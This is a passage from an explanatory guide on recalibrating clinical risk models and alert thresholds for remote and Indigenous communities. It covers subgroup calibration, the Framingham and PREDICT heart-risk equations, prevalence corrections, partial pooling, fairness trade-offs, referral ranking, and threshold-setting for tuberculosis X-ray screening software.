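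The researchers tested the correction on kidney disease in British records, where patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six months that other patients had. If patients without diabetes had been tested at the higher rate, the expected number of diagnoses among them would have been 1.55 times what the uncorrected model predicted. With the correction, the ratio was 1.01. The simulations are stronger evidence because the researchers knew the true number of cases, which nobody knew for the British records. In the simulations, the ratio for the less-tested group fell from 1.34 to 1.02 with the correction.

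The method suits kidney disease better than skin sores, because it assumes that an illness never gets better. It also assumes that doctors detect late disease equally well in every group. Normalisation can break that assumption, since ordinary charts in Western Australia recorded fewer children with sores, even crusted or weeping ones. The method can correct records only to the standard of the best-monitored group, so it has no well-recorded group to copy if staff overlook the illness in everyone.

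#### Using the sample to train and test models

A small random sample is most useful for testing. Developers should keep it out of the training data and score each version of the model against it, since the examiner's findings do not depend on what the staff or the software wrote. Later samples should be drawn afresh, because staff will remember the children in the first.

A region that can examine only a few hundred people can use the results to estimate the share of illness that goes unrecorded and to test models trained elsewhere, but training a model on such results takes many more people. Jeong and colleagues gave their models blood results for a random 10% of the training participants. Models trained directly on those results found more unrecorded anaemia than models trained on diagnoses and then corrected with the results. The two approaches did equally well for diabetes and kidney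 disease. But the 10% sample was up to about 15,000 people, far more than a remote region could examine.

Families also need a reason to take part. Parents in the Pilbara interviews said that painful penicillin injections had made their children afraid of the clinic, and Amgarth-Duff and colleagues cite a trial in which a short course of oral antibiotics worked about as well. They also found that many parents and carers doubted practitioners' ability to manage skin infections. Children whose sores never get into the record are more likely to be examined if the visit ends in treatment their families accept. If those children stay away, the sample will miss them too.

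## Recalibrating risk predictions for a community or subgroup

Once a clinic has reliable outcome data, it can compare them with a model's predictions. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a heart attack, and 200 of them have one, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But 800 of the patients live in a city, where 120 (15%) have a heart attack, and 200 live in remote communities, where 80 (40%) do. If doctors offer treatment at a predicted risk of 25% or more, they treat nobody, even though the true risk in the remote communities is above that threshold.

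### Measuring calibration in a subgroup

The simplest measure is the number of observed events divided by the number expected from the model's predictions (O/E). In the example, O/E is 1.0 overall, 0.75 in the city and 2.0 in the remote communities. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) instead subtracts each patient's predicted risk from their outcome (1 or 0) and averages the differences. The result is −5 percentage points for the city and +20 for the remote communities.

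An average can be right while the individual predictions are wrong, so a second measure, the calibration slope, describes their spread. A statistician fits the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk,

where the odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event. A slope b of 1 means that the spread is right. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A plot shows the same errors in more detail: group patients into bands of predicted risk, plot the average prediction in each band against the share who had the event, and draw a separate line for each community or ethnic group.

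These measures can disagree. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, published in 2026, reports an O/E of 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 1.5 percentage points for Black patients and 0.8 to 1.2 for the other groups, because overestimates at some risk levels cancelled underestimates at others in the O/E. These errors were small, but larger ones can cancel in the same way.

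The C statistic, also called the AUROC, does not detect miscalibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) makes this criticism of fairness tests for AI that detects skin cancer, which have mostly relied on the AUROC.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study, describes a model that predicts death within 30 days from the first six hours in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.897 overall and ranged from 0.878 to 0.914 across racial groups. But average predicted and observed risk differed by 2.4 percentage points among 895 Black patients, and by 3.0 points in the opposite direction among 1,826 patients whose race was "other or unknown". The researchers marked both groups for recalibration before use.

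If about 10% of the Black patients died, chance could produce a gap of up to 2 points in a group that size, and the researchers checked many groups, which makes a chance gap more likely. The larger gap, in the "other or unknown" group, is harder to explain by chance, but that category reflects missing records rather than a community. A correction fitted to it would stop working when the hospital improved its record-keeping.

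#### Searching for groups nobody listed

Checking calibration only in the listed groups can miss errors in others. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) presents an audit that first finds pockets of patients whose predictions are wrong, then identifies who is in them. One test used synthetic data from a well-known US study of an algorithm that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill White patients, so the algorithm understated their needs even though it was roughly calibrated for costs.

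When the researchers converted the score into a prediction of illness, they detected no overall error. In an audit, however, they found that it underpredicted illness in a subgroup with a third of the patient-years and overpredicted it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that subgroup, and a racial gap remained within it. Auditing the score against costs would have missed the problem, just as auditing against charts that omit skin sores would miss the sores.

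### Heart-risk scores in First Nations Australians

The Framingham equations estimate a person's risk of heart disease or stroke from age, sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol. They come from a study of mostly white Americans that began in 1948, and Australian guidelines relied on them until 2023.

*Validation and recalibration of the Framingham cardiovascular disease risk models* (Hua, McDermott and colleagues, 2017) tested the Framingham models on 1,448 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults from 26 remote communities in Far North Queensland. The participants had a health check between 1998 and 2000, and the researchers followed them through hospital and death records until 2014. The 1991 Framingham equation predicted that 6.8% would have a cardiovascular event within five years, but 10.0% did, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of about 1.5.

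The researchers then recalibrated the 2008 version of the equation, which has the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(Σ β(X − M)).

S is the share of people with average risk factors who stay free of disease, X is a patient's risk factors, M is the group's average risk factors, and each β is the weight of one factor. Hua and colleagues replaced S and M with local values but kept every β, so smoking or high blood pressure multiplied a person's risk by the same amount as in Framingham.

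| Age | Observed five-year risk | 1991 equation | 2008 equation, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 35–44 | 3.9% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| 45–54 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 11.9% |
| 55–74 | 21.7% | 15.5% | 22.7% |
| All | 10.0% | 6.8% | 10.4% |

The recalibrated equation fitted much better overall, and it placed 322 people above 15% risk, compared with 166 for the 1991 equation. But it overestimated risk for people aged 35 to 44, for whom the 1991 equation had happened to be accurate. It also overestimated ten-year risk for people aged 55 to 74, predicting events in 43.1% when 32.8% had one. Comparing the ten-year figures for the youngest and oldest groups gives a calibration slope of about 0.7, which suggests that Framingham's weights were too steep for these communities. The ranking of people by risk hardly changed, with a C statistic of 0.67 before and after recalibration.

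Other studies found errors in the same direction but of different sizes. *Better Indigenous Risk stratification for Cardiac Health study (BIRCH) protocol* describes research by Wang and colleagues in remote Aboriginal communities, where Framingham predicted 4.4 cases of coronary heart disease per 1,000 people a year and 11.0 occurred. Among younger women, the observed rate was more than 30 times the predicted rate, though the ratio was so high partly because the predicted rate was so low.

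In *Performance of cardiovascular risk prediction equations in Indigenous Australians*, Barr, Barzi and colleagues (2020) tested five equations on combined cohorts with 3,618 participants. Four underestimated risk, by between 14% and 55%, and the error was greater for women and younger people. The fifth was a version of Framingham to which the Central Australian Rural Practitioners Association had applied a single upward adjustment. It was well calibrated overall but overestimated risk in younger people and people without diabetes.

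### The current equations in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's PREDICT equations use ethnicity as an input. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues derived them in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients* (2018), using data from 401,752 people who had a heart-risk check between 2002 and 2015. About 51,000 of these people were Māori. After adjustment for age, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol, deprivation and medicines, Māori women had 1.48 times the rate of cardiovascular events of European women, and Māori men had 1.34 times the rate of European men.

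In the paper's worked example, a 55-year-old European woman with diabetes who used to smoke has a five-year risk of 5.1%. The same equation gives a Māori woman with identical answers a risk of 7.5%.

Predicted and observed risks differed by no more than half a percentage point in any tenth of the population. Those comparisons grouped people by sex and level of risk, not by ethnic group. Entering ethnicity as a multiplier makes the average prediction roughly right for Māori in the original data, but assumes the multiplier is the same at ages 35 and 70.

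New Zealand has since moved towards separate equations. Te Whatu Ora's *HISO 10071 2019 CVD Risk Assessment Data Standard* noted that equations for Māori, Pacific and South Asian people were being developed. *Multimorbidity and cardiovascular prevention in primary care*, published in 2026, uses newer equations for each sex and ethnic group and describes their estimates for Māori as improved, though the equations were still unpublished.

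Australia adapted PREDICT for the calculator it introduced in 2023. Paige, Banks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Development and calibration of the 2023 Australian cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations* that they excluded Māori, Pacific, Middle Eastern, Latin American and African people from the New Zealand data because Australia's population is different. They also dropped ethnicity as an input because New Zealand's categories did not fit Australia.

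They then multiplied each predicted risk by the ratio of Australian to New Zealand cardiovascular death rates for the person's age and sex. For example, the multiplier for a 65-year-old man is 0.8, so a predicted risk of 14% becomes 11.2%. This assumes that the ratio of death rates matches the ratio of rates of new cases, which would be wrong if heart patients were more likely to survive in one country than the other.

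Paige and colleagues lacked the data to recalibrate for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and warn that the calculator may underestimate this group's risk. CVD Check's *Consider reclassification factors*, part of the official guideline, says there are no data on the calculator's accuracy for First Nations people. It asks doctors to consider moving these patients to a higher risk category after assessing their clinical, psychological and socioeconomic circumstances and how common heart disease is in their community.

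The adjustment can change treatment. Australia classes a five-year risk of 10% or more as high and 5% to 10% as intermediate. If the new calculator underestimated risk as much as the 1991 equation did in Far North Queensland, a person with a true risk of 12% would be given about 8% and classed as intermediate. A doctor would have to remember to make the adjustment to move that person into the high category, and software that uses the calculator's output will not make it.

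### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Some models estimate whether a patient has a disease now, such as tuberculosis or kidney disease. If the disease is more common in the new community and nothing else differs, a developer can correct the predictions without local follow-up.

A diagnostic model in effect starts from the odds that anyone in its training data has the disease, then multiplies them by the strength of the evidence from the patient's signs. To correct the result, divide it by the original prevalence odds and multiply it by the local ones:

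corrected odds = predicted odds × (local prevalence odds ÷ original prevalence odds).

Suppose developers trained a model where 5% of patients had the disease, and a clinic uses it where 30% do.

1. The original prevalence odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053.
2. The local prevalence odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429.
3. The ratio is 8.14.
4. A prediction of 10% has odds of 0.10/0.90 = 0.111.
5. Multiplying by 8.14 gives odds of 0.905, which is a risk of 0.905/1.905, or about 47%.

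The correction adds the most percentage points to mid-range risks, raising a prediction of 50% to 89% but one of 2% to only 14%. Multiplying the risks themselves by six, the ratio of the two prevalences, would turn a 20% prediction into an impossible 120%.

The local prevalence has to come from a random sample of patients, because a rate taken from incomplete records would leave the predictions too low.

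#### When the signs of disease differ

The correction adjusts only for prevalence. It assumes that the signs shown by ill people don't differ between the two places, and that those shown by well people don't either. *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Oncology*, a 2026 review, lists prevalence, treatment practice, laboratory monitoring and the mix of patients among the differences between hospitals that can spoil calibration.

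Suppose the model relies on one sign, such as a raised inflammatory marker, which appeared in 57% of patients with the disease and 27% of patients without it in the training data. At 5% prevalence, a patient with the sign has a 10% risk and a patient without it has a 3% risk. In the new community, 30% of patients have the disease. The table compares the corrected predictions with the true risks in two situations. In the first, other infections cause the sign in 50% of patients without the disease. In the second, people reach the clinic later in their illness, so 90% of patients with the disease have the sign.

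| | Sign present | Sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 10% | 3% |
| After the prevalence correction | 47% | 20% |
| True risk with widespread co-infection | 33% | 27% |
| True risk with late presentation | 59% | 6% |

With co-infection, the sign is not very informative, and the corrected model gives it too much weight. With late presentation, the sign is more informative than the model assumes, so the clinic would investigate many people without the sign whose risk was 6%, not the 20% the model predicted. Recalibration needs a slope below 1 for co-infection and above 1 for late presentation, and changing the prevalence figure doesn't change the slope.

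#### When the model already counts the cause

For predictions of future illness, the correction can count the same cause twice. Suppose a heart-risk model correctly gives smokers a 12% risk and non-smokers 4%. In a town where a quarter of adults smoke, 6% of adults have an event, while in a town where three-quarters smoke, 10% do. The model is right in both towns because it already accounts for smoking.

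A developer who applied the formula knowing only the two event rates would raise smokers' risk to 19% and non-smokers' to 7%, and would predict events in 16% of people in the second town instead of 10%. In Far North Queensland, 63% of the men smoked, compared with 35% in the Framingham cohort. Developers of such models should compare the number of local events with the number the model predicts from local people's risk factors, rather than compare the event rates of two places.

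### How much of the model to change

If outcomes are available, the developer can estimate the correction from them. The equation for the calibration slope also makes this correction, converting predicted log-odds into corrected log-odds.

Shifting the intercept means estimating a and leaving b at 1, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. This corrects the average predicted risk without changing how people are ranked. The prevalence correction is a special case in which the developer calculates a in advance (here, the logarithm of 8.14) without using outcomes.

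Refitting the slope as well can be necessary to correct predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. In New Zealand, for example, the American Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk by 62% in women and 41% in men. After Pylypchuk and colleagues replaced the baseline risk with a local one, the equations still overestimated risk for the 30% of women and 20% of men at highest risk. In Singapore, recalibrating the same equations improved both the average and the spread of predicted risks across ethnic groups in one cohort, according to *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026). In a second cohort, some errors remained among Chinese men and women and Malay women.

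Retraining re-estimates all of a model's weights, so the model can learn that a sign means something different locally. The gain can be small even with a lot of data. *Mitigating health inequities with machine learning*, a study of 2.4 million people in England who had COVID-19, compared separate models for each ethnic group with a single model for everyone. The separate models predicted heart attacks, strokes and similar events about as well as the single model, with some improvement in calibration. Their ranking of people by risk improved most for the African and Arab groups.

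Multicalibration requires predictions to be right in many overlapping groups at once, such as women, smokers, people with diabetes, residents of each community, and combinations of these. For every group on the list and every band of predicted risk, the average prediction must be within a small tolerance of the observed rate. The algorithm works by repeated correction:

1. Find the group and risk band with the largest gap between predicted and observed risk.
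2. Shift the predictions for the people in it by the size of the gap.
3. Check every group again, because a correction for smokers also changes the average for women.
4. Stop when no gap is larger than the tolerance.

This would have caught the recalibrated Framingham equation's error at ages 35 to 44. It protects only groups that are on the list and large enough to measure.

All these methods can underestimate untreated risk when treatment has prevented events, as can any update to a model already in use. Pylypchuk and colleagues estimated that new preventive medicines during follow-up could have lowered the observed risk by at most 5% in relative terms in any band of their data, so a risk of 20% would have appeared as no lower than 19%. The effect could be much larger for a model that prompts an effective treatment straight away.

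#### A community of 800 people

Suppose a remote community has 800 residents, including 400 adults aged 30 to 74 without heart disease. At the rate in Far North Queensland, 40 of these adults would have a cardiovascular event in five years. If the clinic has recorded everyone's risk factors and the model predicted 27 events, the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.0. The clinic can tell that the model's predictions are too low, but not whether to raise them by a tenth or double them.

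Complete records are unlikely. In June 2025, 55% of First Nations regular clients aged 35 to 74 without known heart disease had the necessary risk factors recorded, and 51% in very remote areas, according to the Indigenous HPF, Australia's performance framework for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health. With half the adults assessed, the community has 20 usable events, and the interval widens to about 1.0 to 2.2, which just includes 1.0, the value for a model that needs no correction. Adults without records may also have a different risk from those who attend.

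The table gives rough requirements. Its figures for the intercept and slope assume that 10% of people have an event and that the model ranks people by risk as well as Framingham did in Far North Queensland.

| Change | What it needs | With 40 events |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Local prevalence from a random sample, and the same signs of disease in both places | Possible without outcomes |
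| Intercept shift | About 100 events to estimate O/E to within 20% | Rough estimate |
| Slope refit | About 280 events to estimate the slope to within 0.2 | Slope uncertain by about 0.5 either way |
| Retraining | Usually many events for every weight | Not feasible |
| Multicalibration | About 100 events in every group and risk band for the same 20% accuracy | Not feasible |

PREDICT has 19 weights for each sex, so refitting them on 40 events split between men and women would provide about one event per weight, and the resulting equation would mostly reflect chance. Under multicalibration, the group of women who smoke and have a predicted risk of 10–15% might contain 15 people. If their true risk were 12%, there would be a 15% chance that none of them had an event, and the algorithm could then cut their predicted risk to zero.

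A larger local service can train simple models. In *Using predictive risk modelling to identify patients with hidden health needs*, Tennakoon, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2024) used records from an urban Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community-controlled health service in southeast Queensland. With data from 2,258 patients, they predicted who would miss a health check over the next two years with an AUROC of 0.77. For poor self-rated wellbeing, they had answers from only 1,009 patients, and the AUROC was 0.65. The wellbeing data also included fewer cases, with about 220 patients reporting poor wellbeing compared with about 900 who missed a check. The smaller sample may not explain the whole gap, since the outcomes differ.

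Even very large databases can have too few patients in narrow subgroups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to examine where two models disagreed about the same patients. A broad group of heart patients was large enough for a firm result, but the high estimate for a narrower group, defined by age and heart disease, was too uncertain to act on.

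#### Partial pooling across communities

A small community's own correction is noisy, while the average correction for its region ignores local differences. Partial pooling uses a weighted average of the two. It works like shrinking one patient's setpoint towards a group average, but is applied to the logarithm of a community's observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio.

The community's own figure has a weight of τ²/(τ² + 1/O), where τ is the standard deviation of the true log observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) between communities and O is the number of events observed in this one. For example, if the regional O/E is 1.47 and τ is 0.25, communities typically differ from the average by about a quarter.

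| Events expected | Events observed | Community's own O/E | Weight on it | Pooled O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 56% | 1.74 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 24% | 1.14 |
| 100 | 200 | 2.0 | 93% | 1.95 |

The community with five events gets a correction slightly above 1. Its own figures alone would have halved everyone's predicted risk because of a few years with few events. The community with 200 events keeps almost exactly its own result. A region can pool the slope in the same way, and about seven communities of 800 people would provide the 280 events needed in five years.

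Hua and colleagues pooled their 26 communities completely, which gave one correction for all of them. That was sensible with an average of 56 participants per community, but complete pooling can't reveal a community whose risk is unusually high. Partial pooling can, but it needs enough communities to estimate τ. With only four or five, the estimate is little better than a guess, so the analyst should show the results for several values of τ.

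Pooling also assumes that there is no known reason for a particular community to differ. If people with kidney failure have moved to a community to be near its dialysis unit, shrinking its estimated risk towards the regional average would understate the true risk. The analyst could include kidney disease in the model or pool that community with similar ones. A low O/E also needs checking, because a clinic that loses track of people who move away will count too few events.

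### Why calibrated scores have unequal error rates

Many fairness checks require a model to have the same false-positive rate (the share of well people it flags) and the same false-negative rate (the share of ill people it misses) in every group. In 2016 and 2017, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* and Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* proved versions of the same theorem. If the prevalence of a condition differs between two groups, a score that is calibrated in both cannot also have equal error rates in both, unless it predicts perfectly.

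The proof for average scores is short. Let p be a group's prevalence, s₁ the average score of its ill members and s₀ the average score of its well members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its prevalence:

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁).

The left-hand side is the prevalence odds, which differ between the two groups. The right-hand side would be the same for both if ill people had the same average score in each group and well people did too. Those averages therefore can't both match unless prediction is perfect, with s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1.

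The same conflict appears with yes-or-no flags. Suppose that in each of two places, half the people flagged are ill and the flag catches 60% of ill people.

| Of 1,000 people | City, 10% prevalence | Remote community, 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Well and flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Ill and missed | 40 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 60 of 900 = 7% | 180 of 700 = 26% |

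In both places, a flag means a 50% chance of illness, and the model misses the same share of ill people. An auditor who compared only false-positive rates would conclude that the model is unfair to the remote community. To bring the community's rate down to 7%, the developer would have to raise the cut-off there, and the clinic would miss more ill people. Some people would go without treatment that they would have received in the city at the same level of risk.

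When a decision depends on a person's risk, the check should therefore begin with calibration in each group, measured against the outcome that matters to patients. Any difference in error rates between groups then needs explaining. It may come from different prevalence alone, as here, or from a sign that works less well in one group.

Besides calibration, a model's ranking of people within each group needs checking. A model that gives every adult in a community a 10% risk is calibrated if 10% of them have an event, but it can't help a nurse choose whom to see. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a model that is calibrated across the whole population but leads to worse decisions for men than treating none of them.

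### Group membership or measured causes

The New Zealand figures are the best argument for using ethnicity as an input. Māori had a 34–48% higher rate of cardiovascular events than Europeans with the same recorded risk factors, so an equation without ethnicity would underestimate their risk and leave some of them untreated. Pylypchuk and colleagues included ethnicity and deprivation for this reason and left the explanation to others. (The Australian guideline quotes the two Māori figures with the sexes swapped, so anyone who copies its numbers into software should take them from the original paper.)

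Adjusting lung-function equations for race could hide disease. Here, ethnicity raises the predicted risk for Māori and prompts treatment, but it lowers the predicted risk for Chinese and other Asian New Zealanders by 25–33%. Patients in those groups would get too little treatment if the group average underestimated their risk.

The argument against including ethnicity in risk equations is that it stands in for unmeasured causes. A Māori woman with healthy kidneys, a warm house and a good doctor gets the same multiplier as one with none of these. Broad ethnic groups also hide differences within them. The newer American PREVENT equations leave race out. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, a 2026 study of 542,848 adults, found them well calibrated overall but unevenly so across Asian groups. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s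 PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) found that they worked well in 361,778 Californian primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. Leaving race out can therefore work reasonably well when the other inputs carry enough information, though neither study tested the equations on a remote Indigenous community.

In a community where nearly everyone is Aboriginal, adding an ethnicity input has much the same effect as shifting the intercept, because it multiplies almost every resident's risk by the same number. Deprivation also has this effect when an equation measures it by area, because everyone in a small community has the same score. Neither input helps a nurse decide which of two residents is at greater risk. That requires information that differs between them, such as kidney function, smoking or the number of people sharing a house.

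Kidney function is the strongest candidate for an added predictor. First Nations people have more than twice the rate of chronic kidney disease of other Australians, and the disease raises heart risk at every level of blood pressure and cholesterol. The Australian equation for people with diabetes already includes two kidney tests, the filtering rate and the amount of protein in the urine. For people without diabetes, CVD Check's guidance is to strongly consider a higher risk category if either result is moderately abnormal. The equations already include smoking, but only as current, former or never, so three cigarettes a day count the same as thirty. They account for housing only through area deprivation.

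Adding a cause such as kidney function to a risk model helps only for patients whose records include it. In June 2025, 48% of First Nations regular clients with type 2 diabetes had results for both kidney tests from the past year. If software treats a missing result as normal, the people the clinic sees least will appear healthiest. Until the records improve, a community's risk model needs both the measured causes and a correction for the risk they leave unexplained. The correction should be a separate, visible number that developers re-estimate each time they add a cause. If kidney function explains part of the excess risk, the correction will shrink, and keeping the old value would count that part twice.

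## Choosing what to alert on when most patients have something wrong

Suppose 60 adults visit a remote clinic in a week and 57 of them have at least one result outside the standard range. An alert for any abnormal result singles out the three people who need the least attention, and leaves the nurse to sort the other 57 unaided. Better ranges and recalibrated risks remove some of these alerts. But in a community with a lot of diabetes, kidney disease and infection, most of the alerts that remain will be correct, and the nurse still has to decide whom to see first. Four questions can separate one ill patient from another:

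- How severe is the problem? A haemoglobin of 70 g/L and one of 100 g/L both count as anaemia, but the first is far more dangerous.
- How urgent is it, meaning how much does the patient lose by waiting a week?
- How much has it changed from the patient's usual level?
- What can the clinic do about it, with the staff, tests and medicines it has?

Ranking patients by severity often gives a different order from ranking them by urgency. A man whose creatinine has been 140 µmol/L for years has a more severe problem than a woman whose creatinine has risen from 70 to 110 in three months, but hers is more urgent. An alert system therefore needs a way to combine the two.

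### How high a risk justifies acting

Suppose a patient has a probability p of having a treatable illness. If the clinic acts and the patient is ill, the patient gains a benefit B. If the patient is well, the action does harm H, such as a wasted journey or an unnecessary drug. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H, so it is worthwhile when p × B is the larger of the two. Rearranged, the rule is to act when

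p > H / (H + B).

If the benefit of finding a true case (B) is 19 times the harm of a false alarm (H), the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The threshold for the same illness can differ by place, because a false alarm may take up an afternoon at a hospital in a city but mean a flight and several days away from children or work in a remote community. If that makes H four times as large and B stays the same, the threshold rises to 4/23, or about 17%. If no treatment is available after referral, B is zero and a referral alert has no purpose.

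The formula does not include prevalence. If half the adults at a clinic are above the threshold, the rule gives no reason to raise it, because each of them would still gain from the action. The rule requires calibrated risks, since if a model reports half of each patient's true risk, a 10% threshold triggers an alert only at a true risk of 20%. It also requires someone to assign values to H and B. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of tuberculosis X-ray software, that such trade-offs are value judgements and that affected communities should take part in them.

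### Ranking patients for five referral places

The threshold rule assumes that the clinic can act for everyone who qualifies. Suppose instead that it can send five patients a week to the regional hospital, and that eight people on this week's list have something wrong. Emergencies leave at once and are not on the list. The table gives each patient's probability p of having the suspected problem and the benefit B of going this week instead of staying under the clinic's care. An unnecessary trip does harm H of 2 points. The average gain from sending a patient is p × B − (1 − p) × H. All the numbers are invented.

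| Patient | Suspected problem | p | B | Threshold | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, creatinine steady at 140 for years | Kidney disease | 95% | 1 | 67% | 0.9 |
| Woman, haemoglobin steady at 100 | Iron deficiency | 90% | 1 | 67% | 0.7 |
| Man, low lung volumes, unchanged | Chronic lung disease | 70% | 2 | 50% | 0.8 |
| Woman, creatinine up from 70 to 110 | New kidney damage | 60% | 10 | 17% | 5.2 |
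| Child, ear discharging for months | Growth behind the eardrum | 50% | 14 | 13% | 6.0 |
| Man, haemoglobin down from 130 to 85 | Bleeding from the bowel | 40% | 12 | 14% | 3.6 |
| Woman with diabetes and a foot ulcer | Bone infection | 35% | 15 | 12% | 4.0 |
| Man, chest pain when walking | Narrowed heart arteries | 25% | 18 | 10% | 3.0 |

All eight patients are above their own thresholds, so the rule would refer all of them. Ranking them by probability alone would give the places to the patients in the first five rows, for a total gain of 13.6. Ranking by average gain would send the last five instead, for a total of 21.8. The patients with the most certain diagnoses gain least from the trip because the clinic can treat or monitor their illness.

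The last place is the least certain. If the benefit for the man with chest pain were 8 points instead of 18, his gain would fall from 3.0 to 0.5, and the man with steady kidney disease would go instead. Software should therefore show the nurse the probability and the reason behind each position, so that she can correct the software's mistakes. She may know that the woman with the foot ulcer has nobody to look after her children this week, or that a visiting surgeon will see the child on Thursday.

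A weekly ranking is also unfair to the man with kidney disease, who will come sixth or lower every week although he would benefit from seeing a specialist at some point. The clinic can raise the estimated benefit of a visit as the time since the last one grows, or reserve one place a month for patients whose illness is stable. It can also provide the care another way, such as by video appointment, which uses none of the five places.

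### Chest X-ray software for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis screening offers the most evidence on how to set an alert when many people have abnormal results. Software scores each chest X-ray, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, on how strongly it resembles tuberculosis. People above a chosen score then give a sputum (lung mucus) sample for a laboratory test that detects the bacterium. South Africa uses this method widely. Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes* (2026) cites December 2024 figures showing that one programme had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics.

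WHO (2021) conditionally recommends allowing the software to replace human readers in screening people aged 15 and over, though it rated the evidence as low certainty. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 WHO statement added that six products had met its performance standards. Neither document sets a threshold that suits everyone.

#### Why a threshold from elsewhere fails

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on the X-rays of 774 people from South Africa's 2017 to 2019 national survey, 258 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.5, which some manufacturers recommend, the most sensitive product flagged 89% of the people with tuberculosis and two others flagged fewer than half.

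The same product can also need different thresholds in different places. In an earlier evaluation, CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity with a threshold of 50 out of 100. In the South African sample, the same version caught only 64% of cases at 50 and needed a threshold of 3 to catch 90%. Stop TB Partnership, an international body that supports tuberculosis programmes, says in its advice on thresholds that developers train each product differently, so an X-ray scored 30 by one product is not as likely to show tuberculosis as an X-ray scored 30 by another.

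A software update can also shift the scores. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of the Lunit software in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. At a clinic that kept its old threshold, the update would have lowered specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%, raising the number of people sent for a needless sputum test from 542 to 769 of every 1,000 without tuberculosis.

Published specificity figures are also hard to compare because studies include different people. Qin and colleagues included only people who had symptoms or an X-ray that the survey doctors thought abnormal. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a 2025 Ugandan study by Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, estimated accuracy for everyone screened, including the many people with clear X-rays and no symptoms. Specificity was 83.6% even at a threshold of 0.1. Three studies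 of the same product that left those people out had found specificities from under 50% to 62% at a threshold that caught 90% of cases. A clinic that screens all adults should expect specificity closer to the Ugandan figure, while one that X-rays only people with a cough should expect the lower figures.

#### Setting a threshold locally

WHO recommends setting the threshold in the place where the software will be used, and its toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* explains how. The basic steps are to X-ray a representative group of local people, test their sputum, plot how many cases each threshold would catch and how many tests it would require, and pick the threshold that suits the programme's aims and its laboratory's capacity.

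The difficulty is finding enough confirmed cases. Using the toolkit's method, Qin and colleagues calculated that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 138 people with confirmed tuberculosis. If 2% of adults have it, a programme must screen and test about 6,900 people to find that many. With 60 cases, the margin of error is nearly 8 points.

Testing everyone is expensive, so many programmes test only the people the software flags and cannot know how many cases it missed. Chen and colleagues recommend also testing a random sample of the people with low scores. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, and the software flags 300, of whom 24 have tuberculosis. The programme also tests one in five of the other 700 and finds two more cases, which suggests about ten among the 700. The software's sensitivity is therefore about 24/34, or 71%. Counting only the cases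 found would give 24/26, or 92%. Because the sample found only two missed cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 40% to 95%, but even this rough estimate shows that the 92% is unreliable.

For smaller programmes, Stop TB Partnership lists three simpler alternatives to a full study: setting a threshold and leaving it, adjusting it when problems appear, and recalibrating it in repeated rounds. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind, developed for people aged 15 and over in Tondo, a district of Manila. Simpler methods suit a region that will never have 138 cases to study, but they can mislead if programmes track only the number of tests and never look for missed cases.

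The threshold rule also applies to choosing what to alert on. Chen and colleagues cite a screening project in the Philippines where raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Most people with low scores had no sputum test, so these are estimates. If 50 of every 1,000 people screened had tuberculosis, the higher threshold would save 170 more tests and miss about three more people, or about 60 tests saved for each extra person missed. The higher threshold makes sense only where 60 tests would do more good elsewhere than finding one person with an infectious and curable disease.

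#### Scars from earlier tuberculosis

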